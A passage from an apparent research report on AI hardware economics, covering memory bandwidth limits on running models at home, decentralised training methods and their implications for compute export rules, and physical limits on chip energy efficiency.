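| Speed limit with an empty cache | 104 tokens/s | 463 tokens/s |
| Speed limit with a full cache | 73 tokens/s | 328 tokens/s |
| Full conversations that fit at once | 1 | 37 |
| Combined speed limit for those conversations | 73 tokens/s | about 1,060 tokens/s |

Real systems run more slowly than these upper limits. Still, 73 tokens a second is much faster than people read, so a gaming card is adequate for one person using a model of this size.

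Doubling the RTX 5090's peak arithmetic speed would not make it generate text faster here. Each parameter needs one multiplication and one addition per token, so generating 104 tokens a second takes about 6.7 trillion operations a second, which is under 2% of the card's peak on 16-bit numbers.

Data centres use more of their chips' computing capacity by serving many users at once, since one read of the model's weights can produce a token for each user. This takes more memory, because each conversation needs its own cache. The MI355X can hold the model and 37 full conversations, and could produce about 14 times as much text as an RTX 5090. Fourteen RTX 5090s would have cost up to $35,000 in 2025, when an H100 cost about $26,000, so a data centre has no obvious advantage in hardware cost for a model this small.

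For larger models, memory capacity matters more than speed. Epoch AI estimates that an RTX 5090 can hold a 4-bit model of up to about 40 billion parameters, with room for an 8,000-token conversation. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with freely available weights, has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 362 gigabytes. Two MI355Xs can hold them, but a home user would need twelve RTX 5090s, and how well these worked together would depend on the links between them.

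Data-centre operators can also split a model across many accelerators to use their combined bandwidth, but each added accelerator helps less than the last. Epoch AI's model of inference costs suggests that the speed of serving a model of this kind rises with the cube root of the accelerators' memory bandwidth, so memory eight times as fast would only double the speed. This is largely because delays in sending messages between chips become the bottleneck.

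### Memory improves more slowly than arithmetic

Between 2007 and 2025, the peak speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory capacity doubled only every 3.29 years and bandwidth every 3.41. Arithmetic per unit of bandwidth therefore grew by about 32% a year. If that continued for twenty years, a new chip would have nearly 280 times as much arithmetic per byte of bandwidth as one today. Designers would surely stop adding arithmetic units well before then, since customers would have no use for most of them.

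Engineers call this widening gap the memory wall. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of chip designs, identifies the memory wall and the difficulty of programming new hardware as the field's main constraints, ahead of any shortage of arithmetic capacity.

Bandwidth per dollar improved even more slowly. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that it grew by 4.6% a year for cards with GDDR memory, doubling every 15 years, and by 7.8% a year for GDDR and HBM cards together, doubling every 9 years. At those rates, a dollar would buy 2.5 to 4.5 times as much bandwidth after twenty years, compared with about 940 times as much 16-bit arithmetic at the growth rate in the same data.

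Adjusting for inflation raises the growth in bandwidth per dollar to between 7% and 10.5%, or a doubling every seven to ten years.

If arithmetic price-performance grows 30% a year, chips totalling 12 million TPP would take about eight years to fall from $8.6 million to $1 million. The price of the memory bandwidth those chips provide would take 22 to 31 years to fall that far. Memory is therefore a reason to expect that running very large models for many users will stay expensive much longer than the trend in arithmetic price-performance implies.

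There are two reasons to be cautious about these rates. They divide memory speed by the price of the whole card, including Nvidia's margin, and they cover only data-centre products. Consumer cards offer much more bandwidth per dollar. An RTX 5090 at $2,500 provides about 0.7 gigabytes a second per dollar, while an H100, which reads 3,350 gigabytes a second by Nvidia's specifications, provides about 0.13. Consumer cards are still behind because each one holds too little memory for a large model.

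Export limits based on TPP don't account for memory bandwidth. The H20 has less than a twentieth of the B300's TPP but, by Nvidia's specifications, half its memory bandwidth. The gap between them in generating text is therefore far smaller than the gap in TPP. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, listed on its page *AI chips*, that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed.

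### Why fast memory is expensive

A stack of HBM contains up to 16 memory chips joined by vertical connections, and it exchanges data with the processor over 1,024 connections, or 2,048 in the newest version. One stack of the HBM4 that Ma and Patterson use in their comparison transfers 1,638 gigabytes a second, almost as much as all the memory on an RTX 5090. A standard DDR5 module in an ordinary computer transfers 51 gigabytes a second.

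Taller stacks and denser chips are harder to make and package. Ma and Patterson report that HBM prices rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth. From 2022 to 2025, DDR4 prices fell 46% per gigabyte and 55% per unit of bandwidth. They expect HBM and DDR4 prices to keep diverging in the long term. However, memory prices swing widely from year to year, so the 2022–2025 comparison is weak evidence for a long-term trend.

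Progress in the underlying memory chips is also slowing. Their capacity used to quadruple every three to six years, but quadrupling from the 8-gigabit chips of 2014 will take more than ten years.

Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in large quantities for these accelerators. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), all three had effectively sold out, and some customers had offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. Epoch expects the shortage to last through 2027. Four American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used nearly all of the world's HBM in the second half of 2025. Epoch estimates that memory accounted for about 63% of their spending on chip components at the end of 2025, and the processor for only about 13%.

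As a result, fast memory is heavily concentrated in data centres. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped by the five largest designers have a combined bandwidth of 68 to 75 million terabytes a second, and that this total has grown more than fourfold a year. Matching it would take about 40 million RTX 5090s. Some of the chips may not be in use, but someone who can run a model at home can still run far fewer copies of it than a large AI company can.

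Consumer devices don't use HBM, but the 2026 shortage of conventional memory affected them too. Tom's Hardware reported rises in contract prices that together tripled them over the first half of the year, though part of this was a projection. If memory makes up 15% of the cost of an ordinary laptop, a tripling adds 30% to the total. For a desktop with enough memory to run large models, where memory might be 40% of the cost, it adds 80%. The shortage therefore raised costs most for the consumer machines that would otherwise have come closest to data-centre hardware.

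### How far behind are models that run at home?

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on a single gaming card with the best models anywhere. For the first group, it counted open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) with up to 28 billion parameters while the RTX 4090 was the top card, and up to 40 billion after the RTX 5090 replaced it. It then drew a trend line through the leading scores in each group and measured how many months separated the two lines.

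| Benchmark | What it measures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | combined score on several tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | questions on many academic subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | users' preferences between answers | 12.4 months |

OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA-Diamond in December 2024. EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% in July 2025.

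The lag in ordinary use is probably longer than the lags in the first three rows. Epoch AI notes that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, which may be why the lag is longest on LM Arena, where users judge the answers. The index also includes the other two academic tests, so the three short lags are not independent evidence.

The analysis also assumed conversations of only 8,000 tokens. Models that reason before answering can produce 20,000 tokens, which Epoch AI estimates would require a cache of about 15 gibibytes (16 gigabytes). An RTX 5090 would then have room for a model of about 25 billion parameters, rather than 40 billion. Software agents that work for hours need even longer contexts. Ahmad Osman, who runs models on his own hardware, said in a talk published by AI Engineer that no local model worked properly in Claude Code, Anthropic's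 programming agent, until GLM-4.5 appeared in July 2025.

Epoch AI left out models too large to fit entirely in the card's memory. Someone willing to accept slower output can run a larger model by keeping part of it in the computer's ordinary memory, and counting such models would shorten the lag somewhat.

Evidence from 2026 mostly concerns open-weight models of any size. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by about four months since January, on an index that combines many benchmarks. In cybersecurity, the gap was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI. Models that fit on a gaming card must lag by at least this much, since they cannot beat the best open-weight model of any size.

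Osman's forecast implies a much longer lag. He expects a single RTX 5090 to run a model as capable as GLM-5.2, one of the largest open-weight models of 2026, by late 2027, roughly 18 months after his talk (AI Engineer, 2026). If GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the best closed models, the gaming card would be nearly two years behind the frontier. This is one practitioner's estimate, which he called conservative. The evidence as a whole seems most consistent with a lag of between six months and two years, with the longer end more likely for demanding work.

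### What could narrow the gap

Lowering the precision of model weights from 16 bits to 4 cuts the bytes that a chip must store and read nearly fourfold, and Epoch AI's lag estimates already include that gain. Since one bit is the minimum, lower precision can provide at most another fourfold reduction.

Speculative decoding is another one-time gain. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass through its weights, using some of the arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle. Epoch AI estimates that this can double the speed of large models without making the output worse or more expensive.

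Mixture-of-experts models divide their weights into many blocks, called experts, and read only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token, so a chip reads about 20 gigabytes instead of 362. The approach also works for small models. Qwen3 30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token, and its July 2025 version scored 71% on GPQA-Diamond, just behind EXAONE's 74%.

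A mixture-of-experts model reads only some of its weights for each token, which reduces the need for bandwidth but not for capacity, since the whole model still has to be in memory. Ma and Patterson think these models make the memory problem worse overall, because developers respond by building much larger models. Developers could reduce the active share of the weights further, but each reduction saves less time once most of what the chip reads is the context cache.

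Desktop computers with a large memory shared between the processor and the graphics unit suit such models well. In 2025 Apple sold a Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory and 819 gigabytes a second of bandwidth for about $9,500. It could hold DeepSeek-V3 at 4 bits, which is far too large for any gaming card, and generate at most about 40 tokens a second.

The step to shared memory is also hard to repeat. Kimi K2, another Chinese open-weight model from 2025, has a trillion parameters and needs about 540 gigabytes at 4 bits, too much for that Mac. Further growth in capacity depends on the price of ordinary memory, which rose sharply in 2026, and on denser memory chips, which are arriving more slowly than before.

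High-bandwidth flash, proposed by Ma and Patterson, could bring another large increase in memory capacity. It stacks the kind of chips found in solid-state drives. One stack would hold 512 gigabytes, about ten times as much as an HBM4 stack, and read them at the same speed. Flash wears out if it is rewritten too often, so it suits a model's weights, which stay fixed while the model runs, but not the cache. The proposal is aimed at data centres, and the memory would help home users only if manufacturers could make it cheaply.

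Better small models are the only improvement here that developers have repeated several times. Microsoft's Phi models, for example, improved while staying nearly the same size. Phi-3 Medium, with 14 billion parameters, scored 33% on GPQA-Diamond in April 2024, where guessing would score 25%. Phi-4 scored 57.5% in December 2024, and Phi-4 Reasoning Plus scored 68.9% in April 2025. All three fit on the same card. Developers get part of this gain by distillation, which they can repeat each time a stronger model appears.

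Osman claims that a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters is now better than Llama 3 405B, which has 15 times as many parameters and came out about a year and a half earlier. If that rate were typical, the number of parameters needed for a given capability would halve every four or five months, much faster than any trend in memory.

Such rapid gains may not last. Some of the Phi improvement came from teaching the model to reason at length, so it generates more tokens per answer and relies more on memory bandwidth. Small models also have less room to store facts. Distillation requires answers from a stronger model, and that model's developer can restrict access to them.

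Even at a much slower rate, with the number of parameters needed for a given capability halving once a year, smaller models would matter more than better consumer hardware. A capability that takes a trillion parameters today would fit within the RTX 5090's limit of 40 billion in about 4.6 years, without any improvement in the card. The top gaming card's memory grew from 24 to 32 gigabytes between 2022 and 2025, or about 14% a year, and continued growth at that rate would shorten the wait only to 3.9 years. Export controls can delay the training of a stronger model, but once someone releases a small version of it, people can run it on cards they already own.

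## Can many slowly connected machines replace a large cluster?

Training a leading model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Rules aimed at large clusters are based on the assumption that only a big data centre has links fast enough for this. Since 2023, training methods in which chips communicate less often have weakened that assumption, but the largest known public run over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of the biggest training runs.

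### Why training needs fast links

Training proceeds in steps. In each step the chips process a batch of text, work out how to adjust every weight so that the model predicts the text better, and apply the adjustment. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe the main ways to divide this work between machines:

| Method | What each machine holds | What it sends | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
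| Data parallelism | the whole model and a share of the text | its proposed change to every weight | once per step |
| Pipeline parallelism | a few consecutive layers | intermediate results for the next layers | for every small batch, forwards and back |
| Tensor parallelism | a slice of every layer | partial results | in every layer |
| Expert parallelism | some experts of a mixture-of-experts model | intermediate results for the tokens an expert handles | in every layer that has experts |

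Large developers combine these methods. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s using data, pipeline and tensor parallelism. Tensor parallelism sends the most data, so engineers normally keep it inside one server, where the links are fastest. DeepSeek, whose chips had slower links within the server, did not use tensor parallelism.

If each layer of a model passes on 8,192 numbers per token, a text of 2,048 tokens produces 268 megabits of intermediate results at 16 bits per number. Pipeline parallelism sends that much in each direction across every boundary between machines. Tensor parallelism sends a similar amount in each layer, and a large model may have 80 layers.

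Data parallelism sends its results less often but in much larger amounts. A model with 70 billion parameters has an update of 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and the usual way of combining updates moves about twice that over each machine's link:

time per exchange = 2 × parameters × bits per weight ÷ link speed

| Link | Speed in each direction | Time for one exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Between chips in one rack | 7,200 Gb/s | 0.3 seconds |
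| Between servers, one port | 400 Gb/s | 5.6 seconds |
| One-gigabit internet connection | 1 Gb/s | 37 minutes |
| Typical home upload | 0.06 Gb/s | 10 hours |

The first speed comes from Nvidia's specifications for its Blackwell chips. The 400-gigabit port figure comes from Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, and the home upload speed from Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

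A data centre is faster than the second row suggests because it spreads each copy of the model over many chips, and each chip exchanges only its own part. With eight chips per copy, the exchange takes 0.7 seconds. DeepSeek-V3 needed about 235,000 training steps. At one exchange per step, the exchanges would take two days in total at 0.7 seconds each, or nearly 17 years at 37 minutes each.

Delay matters as well as bandwidth. A message takes a few microseconds to cross a data centre but tens to hundreds of milliseconds to cross the internet. Tensor parallelism in an 80-layer model needs at least 160 exchanges per step, so a 100-millisecond delay would add at least 16 seconds to each step, however small the messages.

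Experiments confirm that ordinary training methods fail on slow links. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes training a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model on eight A100s with links of 100 to 200 megabits a second. With ordinary data parallelism, the chips spent about 1% of their time computing.

### Communicating less often

Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the best-known alternative, DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), in 2023. Each participant trains its own copy of the model on its own data for a number of steps, H, without contacting the others. The participants then combine their changes:

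new weights = old weights − α × average of (old weights − each participant's weights)

With α = 1, the result is the average of the participants' models. DiLoCo treats the average change as one large training step and adds momentum, which carries over part of the previous changes. This gave much better models than plain averaging.

Machines that exchange updates every H steps instead of every step send H times less data. According to Epoch AI, DiLoCo worked with up to 500 steps between exchanges and lost only a little quality. A later version sends the model in pieces while training continues, so the chips wait less. Participants can also compress their updates. With SparseLoCo, they send only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position, and save the rest for later rounds. This makes each message 146 times smaller. With 30 steps between exchanges,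 they send about 4,400 times less data in total than under ordinary data parallelism.

DiLoCo still requires every participant to hold the whole model, which rules out most home computers for large models. Pluralis Research, the company behind *Agora*, instead uses pipeline parallelism, in which each machine holds only a few layers. It also compresses the intermediate results about a hundredfold. Pipeline parallelism suits big models better than small ones, because computation grows with the square of a layer's width while communication grows only in proportion to the width.

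The evidence on how much these methods reduce model quality is mixed. Epoch AI cites a 2025 study by Charles and colleagues in which going from one participant to eight had the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 participants would need about six times the compute of a single cluster. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained with eight participants matched ordinarily trained ones at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. Neither study provides much evidence about thousands of participants, where the extrapolated penalty would matter most.

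### The largest public runs

Training a dense model takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total for each run is roughly six times its parameter count times its token count. The last column compares that total with the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Participants | Reported efficiency | Grok 4 used |
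|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | up to 14 servers | 82% | 8,000 times as much |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | approved groups only | not given | 1,700 times as much |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | up to 20 servers | 94.5% | 1,000 times as much |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3 × 10²² | 330 machines, mostly consumer GPUs | 63% | 19,000 times as much |

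The efficiency figures measure different things. For INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, they are the share of time the chips spent training rather than communicating. For Pluralis-8B, the figure compares the text processed per unit of computing power with that of an ordinary H100 cluster, which is a harder test.

The figure for Covenant-72B looks too high for ordinary internet connections. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports rounds of 20 minutes' training and 70 seconds' communication, with each participant limited to 110 megabits a second for uploads and 500 for downloads. At the reported compression ratio, one participant's update is about 16 gigabits, which takes 2.4 minutes to upload. Downloading the updates of 19 others takes another ten minutes. Unless those transfers overlapped with training, the chips would have worked only about 62% of the time. The reported 70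 seconds would fit much better if the speeds were in megabytes, which would mean downloads at 4 gigabits a second.

Downloading everyone else's update also takes longer as a network grows. With a thousand participants, each would need over four hours per round on a one-gigabit connection, so a much larger run would have to combine the updates before participants download them.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. It did worse on some common-sense tests, such as HellaSwag (80.6% against 84.3%). Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that differences in data and training recipes make the comparison imperfect. Llama 2 came out in July 2023, so the distributed run roughly matched a leading open-weight model from almost three years earlier. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*,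 notes that the run used about 160 chips, while frontier developers use tens or hundreds of thousands. Those 160 B200s have a combined TPP of about 5.8 million, less than half the threshold in the November 2026 rule on remote access.

Epoch AI calculated in December 2025 that the compute used in distributed training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest ordinary runs. If both rates continued, distributed runs would catch up in about five and a half years. The 2026 runs in the table fall short of the 20-fold pace. Growth at that rate from Epoch AI's upper figure of 6 × 10²³ operations would produce a run of about 10²⁵ by the end of 2026, roughly 20 times the compute used for Covenant-72B.

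Epoch AI doubts that volunteers and small companies will assemble enough chips to catch up this decade. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. A network of that size could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, a fifth of the old US reporting threshold. The Bitcoin network, a more generous comparison, has equipment worth about $30 billion. That would buy an AI data centre of about a gigawatt, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. But Bitcoin pays its participants, and a training network would need a comparable way to reward them.

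### A few large sites linked by fibre

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training by large companies across several data centres from training by communities over the internet. The corporate version is much closer to the frontier. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, according to Epoch AI.

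The main reason to spread training across sites is electricity. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that it is hard to make five gigawatts available in one place. Epoch AI worked out how to train a model with 72 trillion parameters on 10 gigawatts spread over 23 US sites, using ordinary data parallelism. Each step would take about 4.8 seconds of computing. A fibre ring 4,800 kilometres long would add a delay of 24 milliseconds, and sending the update at 6 petabits a second would take about 190 milliseconds. Training would therefore be at most 5% slower than at a single site. The network would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the servers.

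DiLoCo could greatly reduce the need for special fibre. The announcement *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing connections between data centres can often provide. If bandwidth needs grow in proportion to model size, Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model would need 12 to 30 terabits a second, hundreds of times less than 6 petabits a second. Nobody has tested DiLoCo near that scale.

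Google also has reasons to use the method that are unrelated to distance. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, a chip failed every 26 seconds on average. Ordinary training did useful work only 58% of the time, even when it could continue without the failed chips, compared with 88% for training split into eight semi-independent groups. The groups can also use different generations of chip, so older chips remain useful in large runs.

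The sites would be easy to see. Epoch AI's example has about 3.7 million GPUs, which only a few companies could supply. Its smallest site draws 300 megawatts, needs a major grid connection, and contains about 110,000 GPUs, whose combined TPP is more than 300 times the threshold in the November rule. Digging thousands of kilometres of fibre trenches would also require permits in many places.

Outsiders would find it much harder to tell that several sites were training one model. An inspector who looked at each site separately would find 23 ordinary data centres, none able to do the run alone. The "linked data centers" clause in the November rule addresses this by adding up sites that share workloads. Applying the clause depends on operators' network traffic records, especially if developers come to rely on DiLoCo and no longer need unusual fibre.

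### Thousands of small machines

Pluralis-8B is the best evidence so far that home computers can train a model together. Over 40 days, machines joined the run 669 times and left 607 times, and the system kept running when they left. But the model's 8.6 billion parameters would fit on one gaming card, so the run tested the method without producing a model too large for participants to run on their own.

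A 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 160,000 RTX 5090 gaming cards, nearly 500 times as many machines as Pluralis had. This assumes that each card runs at 30% of its peak of about 420 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and that the run matches the 63% efficiency of Pluralis-8B. Any loss of quality from having so many participants would increase the number of cards needed. The 160,000 cards would cost around $400 million.

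These machines would be far less visible than a data centre. Shops sell gaming cards in large numbers without tracking their buyers. 160,000 cards would draw about 93 megawatts, but the load would be spread across many homes and offices. Their traffic would cross ordinary internet connections. Linked computers caused export officials a similar problem in the 1990s.

Open projects are visible for a different reason, because they have to recruit strangers. Covenant-72B recorded at least 70 participants on a public blockchain. Pluralis publishes a dashboard of its run and operates a service that admits each machine and assigns it part of the model. A regulator could therefore find the organisers even if it could not find the machines. Responsibility for the result might be less clear, since Avraham and colleagues designed the system so that no participant holds the full weights.

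The number of cards needed for a fixed amount of compute will fall. If Nvidia's top gaming cards keep getting faster by 11% a year, the same run would need about 20,000 cards after twenty years. At 28% a year, it would need about 1,200. It would not need faster internet connections than today, because the model size and the number of exchanges would stay the same. Distributed training is therefore a weak threat to controls on the frontier, but a more serious one to any limit that stays fixed until the 2040s.

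### Work that needs little communication

Some AI work hardly uses the links between machines. Two copies of a trained model can answer different questions without exchanging data. If each copy runs on 48 chips, 100 sites with 48 chips each can serve as many users as one site with 4,800 chips.

Developers also increasingly train models on text that other models generate, and they can produce that text anywhere. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the model to favour what worked. The machines that make the attempts can use a version of the model that is a few training steps old, so they need new weights only occasionally. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, used this approach in INTELLECT-2 (2025) to improve an existing model of 32 billion parameters. Its network of more than 800 machines used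 about four times as much compute for the attempts as for the training.

If a frontier developer could divide its work in the same proportion, a project of 10²⁶ operations would need a tightly connected cluster for only 2 × 10²⁵ of them. For a 90-day run, that cluster would need about 8,600 H100s instead of 43,000. It would still be eleven times the November rule's threshold, but much less conspicuous than you would expect from the project's total compute.

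That proportion probably doesn't apply to whole projects yet. INTELLECT-2 started from a finished model, so the calculation leaves out pre-training. Generating text also depends on memory, which puts home computers at a disadvantage with large models. Prime Intellect ran its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a single data centre.

Competitions are another way to avoid communication. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes one in which independent participants on the blockchain network behind Covenant-72B took turns trying to improve a 10-billion-parameter model between June and August 2026. Each started from the current best version, which was replaced only when a new version was clearly better. Sending such a model over a one-gigabit connection takes less than three minutes. With so little coordination, much of the work was wasted, and only 203 of 2,163 challenges to the best version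 succeeded.

Work of this kind undermines rules that depend on the size or speed of a cluster. Heim and colleagues proposed chips with fast connections to only a few others. If "a few" meant eight, this would not have stopped Covenant-72B, because each participant needed fast links only between the eight chips in its own server. Limits on the number of chips sold still work, since every copy of a model needs chips wherever it runs. Thresholds on total training compute also still work if they count the compute used to generate synthetic data, as the EU's does. But a regulator has to rely on the developer to report that total, because it cannot be worked out from the largest cluster.

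## How much more efficient can computation physically become?

Forecasts that a fixed amount of compute will be cheap by the 2040s assume that chips keep improving at a steady rate. Physics sets at least one limit on this, because every operation turns some electricity into heat. Conventional chips could probably do 100 to 250 times as much arithmetic per joule as the best accelerators of 2026. At recent rates of progress, they would reach that limit around the early 2040s, but the efficiency estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

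### The minimum energy to erase a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must release heat whenever it destroys information. Erasing a bit means resetting a memory cell to a fixed state, such as 0, whatever it held before. Landauer's principle gives the least heat this can release:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Most physicists accept the principle, though critics have called its derivation circular. Experiments also support it. In 2016 researchers flipped a tiny magnet with about 4.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules, 44% above the minimum. The minimum applies only to infinitely slow erasure. Faster erasure takes extra energy, which doubles when the time halves.

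### Why chips use so much more

An H100 running at full speed uses about 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per 16-bit operation, roughly 250 million times Landauer's minimum. The gap is this large partly because each operation requires many transistors to switch. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports that the chip has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle. If a tenth of them switch in each cycle, which is typical, one operation takes about 15,000 switches. Each switch then uses about 48 attojoules (an attojoule is 10⁻¹⁸ joules), or 17,000 times the minimum.

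Part of that energy is needed to prevent errors. Heat makes electrons move at random, and the chance that this flips a bit falls roughly as e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy that separates 0 from 1. An H100 performs about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switches a second. At 30 kT per switch it would make over a million errors a second, and at 60 kT about one every three months. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) puts the practical minimum at about 100 kT, or 0.4 attojoules. Neural networks tolerate some errors, so chips built for them could use less.

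Reliability explains a factor of about 140. Most of the rest comes from wires. Charging and discharging a wire uses energy equal to its capacitance times the square of the voltage. The capacitance of a centimetre of on-chip wire stayed at about 2 picofarads from 2007 to 2022. Designers used to lower the voltage with each generation of transistors, but it has almost stopped falling, at around 0.7 volts. At much lower voltages, circuits run so slowly that leaking current wastes more energy than the lower voltage saves.

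Moving data over longer distances takes even more energy. The table uses typical figures that Ho and colleagues collected. Manufacturers stack DRAM memory chips to make HBM.

| Step | Energy | Multiple of Landauer's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit operation | about 150 femtojoules | 50 million |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 600 femtojoules | 210 million |
| Reading one bit from DRAM | about 5,000 femtojoules | 1.7 billion |

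Reading a 16-bit number from DRAM takes over 500 times as much energy as calculating with it, so chip designers try to reuse each number many times before fetching another.

Some comparisons with Landauer's minimum give much larger ratios. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts the energy use of current AI hardware at 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ times the thermodynamic limit, mainly because generating one token takes about 10¹² operations, each of which erases many bits. Nobody knows how to generate text with only a few erasures, so this ratio is a poor guide to what better chips could achieve.

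### An estimate of the limit for conventional chips

CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all digital chips. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient it could become if designers optimised everything for energy. Their model adds the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging wires:

energy per operation = (Q × N) + (C × L × N × V²)

Q is the energy of one switch, and N is the number of switches per operation. The model assumes that each switch also charges one wire, whose energy depends on its capacitance per metre (C), its length (L) and the voltage (V). Ho and colleagues left out leakage after calculating that it would usually be negligible. They gave each quantity a range:

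| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (Q) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | earlier estimates for reliable switching |
| Switches per operation (N) | 30 to 3,000 | a bare 4-bit multiplier with a tenth of its transistors switching, up to one ten times as large with all of them switching |
| Capacitance (C) | 20 to 200 picofarads per metre | a tenth of today's value, up to today's value |
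| Wire length (L) | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | five times the spacing between transistor gates |
| Voltage (V) | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | lowest practical value, up to an industry projection |

If every quantity is at the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale, switching uses about 52 attojoules per operation and wires use about 55, which gives roughly 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew values at random from the ranges many times, and the geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. This is lower because whichever component uses more energy in a draw largely determines the total. The standard deviation was 0.7 orders of magnitude, or about a factor of five in either direction.

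Ho and colleagues converted their limit from 4-bit to 16-bit operations to compare it with the H100. A simple multiplier needs about four times as many gates each time the length of its numbers doubles, so they divided the 4-bit figure by 16 and got 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. This is about 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹², and they estimate a 50% chance that improvement will stop by that point.

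The ranges are partly guesswork. N has the widest range and affects both halves of the formula, so the result depends heavily on how much control circuitry designers can remove around the multiplier. The paper gives Landauer's minimum as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is kT without the factor of ln 2, but this error is negligible compared with the range for Q. More seriously, the wire lengths cover only the arithmetic unit. The limit therefore leaves out the energy used to move data to and from memory, while the H100's 700 watts includes it, so the 207-fold gain is possible only if memory also becomes far more efficient.

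*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the energy floor for CMOS much higher, at around 100 femtojoules per operation. It cites Ho and colleagues as one source, but their central estimate is only about 0.2 femtojoules for 4-bit operations and 3.4 for 16-bit ones. Nvidia's newest accelerator already uses about 51 femtojoules per 4-bit operation at peak speed, so 100 cannot be the floor at that precision.

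### How much room was left in 2026

According to Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet, one Rubin GPU performs 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, 17,500 trillion at 8 bits and 4,000 trillion at 16 bits, without counting sparsity. Nvidia's performance comparisons assume 1,800 watts per GPU. The table scales the limit between formats as Ho and colleagues did. Its last two columns show how long the remaining gain would take if efficiency doubled every two years or every three years.

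| Number format | Rubin, operations per joule | Estimated limit | Room left | Doublings | At 2 years each | At 3 years each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 240 times | 7.9 | 16 years | 24 years |
| 8-bit | 9.7 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 120 times | 6.9 | 14 years | 21 years |
| 16-bit | 2.2 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 130 times | 7.0 | 14 years | 21 years |

The room for improvement depends on the number format because Rubin's speed does not follow the scaling rule exactly. Rubin is over four times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, but only twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8.

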